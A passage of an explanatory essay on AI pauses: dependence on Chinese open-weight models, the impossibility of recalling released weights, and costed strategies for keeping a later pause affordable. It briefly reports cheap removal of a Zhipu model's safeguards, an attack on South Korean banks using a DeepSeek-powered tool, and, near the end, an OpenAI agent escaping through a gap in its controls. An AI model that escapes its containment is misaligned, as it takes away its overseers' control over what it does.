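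Some American companies already use Chinese models for a lot of their work. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one helps Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but said it could replace most of the others more easily.

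Those answers are hard to reconcile with the chairmen's warning that removal would take years and cost billions. A company that knows where it uses a model can probably replace it in months. Finding the model may take longer, because developers can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Airbnb and DoorDash also paid nothing to the Chinese developers, so there are no sales records to trace.

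Even a complete search would reach only people who obey the law. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it ran on computers the company controlled, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot delete other people's copies. The committee says anyone can remove the safeguards from a powerful recent model by the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An order to American companies would also not have stopped the attacker who, according to reports the committee cites, breached several South Korean financial institutions using a tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

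The last good time to hold back an open-weight model is therefore before it is published. The American alternatives that the chairmen want would make companies less dependent on China and a ban on Chinese models easier. But if one of those alternatives turned out to be dangerous, nobody could recall it either.

### Keeping a later pause affordable

Collingridge recommended making decisions whose mistakes are easy to notice and correct, rather than concluding that people must choose between acting blindly and acting too late. Companies can make some decisions about AI this way while they are still building their operations around it.

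An insurer can prepare for losing its AI model by keeping a second supplier and testing that supplier's model on real claims. If this preparation keeps the cost of switching to 3, losing the first model costs the insurer 8. Without preparation, switching might cost 30, and the loss would be 35. Signing a contract with the second supplier is not enough, because the insurer learns what switching involves only by trying it. The precaution also fails if both models share a fault, or if both suppliers rent the same underlying model from a third company.

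Retained skills protect against a wider withdrawal. Suppose the insurer can spend 3 to keep enough claims handlers in practice, and that this would save it 15 in rebuilding the department if it had to stop using AI. The insurer gains from this only if the chance of having to stop is above 20%. If customers would also lose 45 while they waited for a new department, society gains from keeping the handlers in practice when the chance is above 5%. At 10%, the insurer will let the skills go although society would do better to keep them, which is an argument for legally requiring insurers to keep them.

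Buildings and grid connections hold their value better when their owners design them for more than one use. If the insurer spends an extra 5 to raise the salvage value of its investment from 10 to 30, the stopping threshold afterward falls from 90 to 70. The extra spending pays for itself if the chance of having to stop is above 25%. It would help less in a general halt, because every owner would be looking for other tenants at once.

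Announcing the conditions for a pause in advance costs less than any of these, but is harder to make believable. A rule that takes effect only when a test shows a model to be dangerous doesn't require anyone to give up a product they already have, so companies may accept it more readily than an immediate pause. By the time a model fails the test, however, the company has already paid to build it and has a reason to dispute the result. OpenAI's policy has this weakness. An outside judge would reduce it, as would a test that the company could not redefine.

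The conditions for ending a pause need as much care. Berg's letter asked for a meeting early the next year, so biologists knew when the moratorium would be reconsidered. A date alone may not reassure investors, though. When Germany shut eight reactors in March 2011, it announced a three-month suspension, but the reactors never reopened. PauseAI would lift its pause only when developers could build provably safe AI, a standard they may never meet. Investors would probably fight such a pause as if it were permanent.

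In September, OpenAI set itself the narrower condition of confirming that it had closed the gap its agent had used, and testing the system further by attacking it, before it resumed training. Outsiders could check such a condition, and it let training restart within days. But a narrow condition can leave other dangers in place. OpenAI had also strengthened its controls before resuming training in August, and the September agent got out through a gap those controls had missed.
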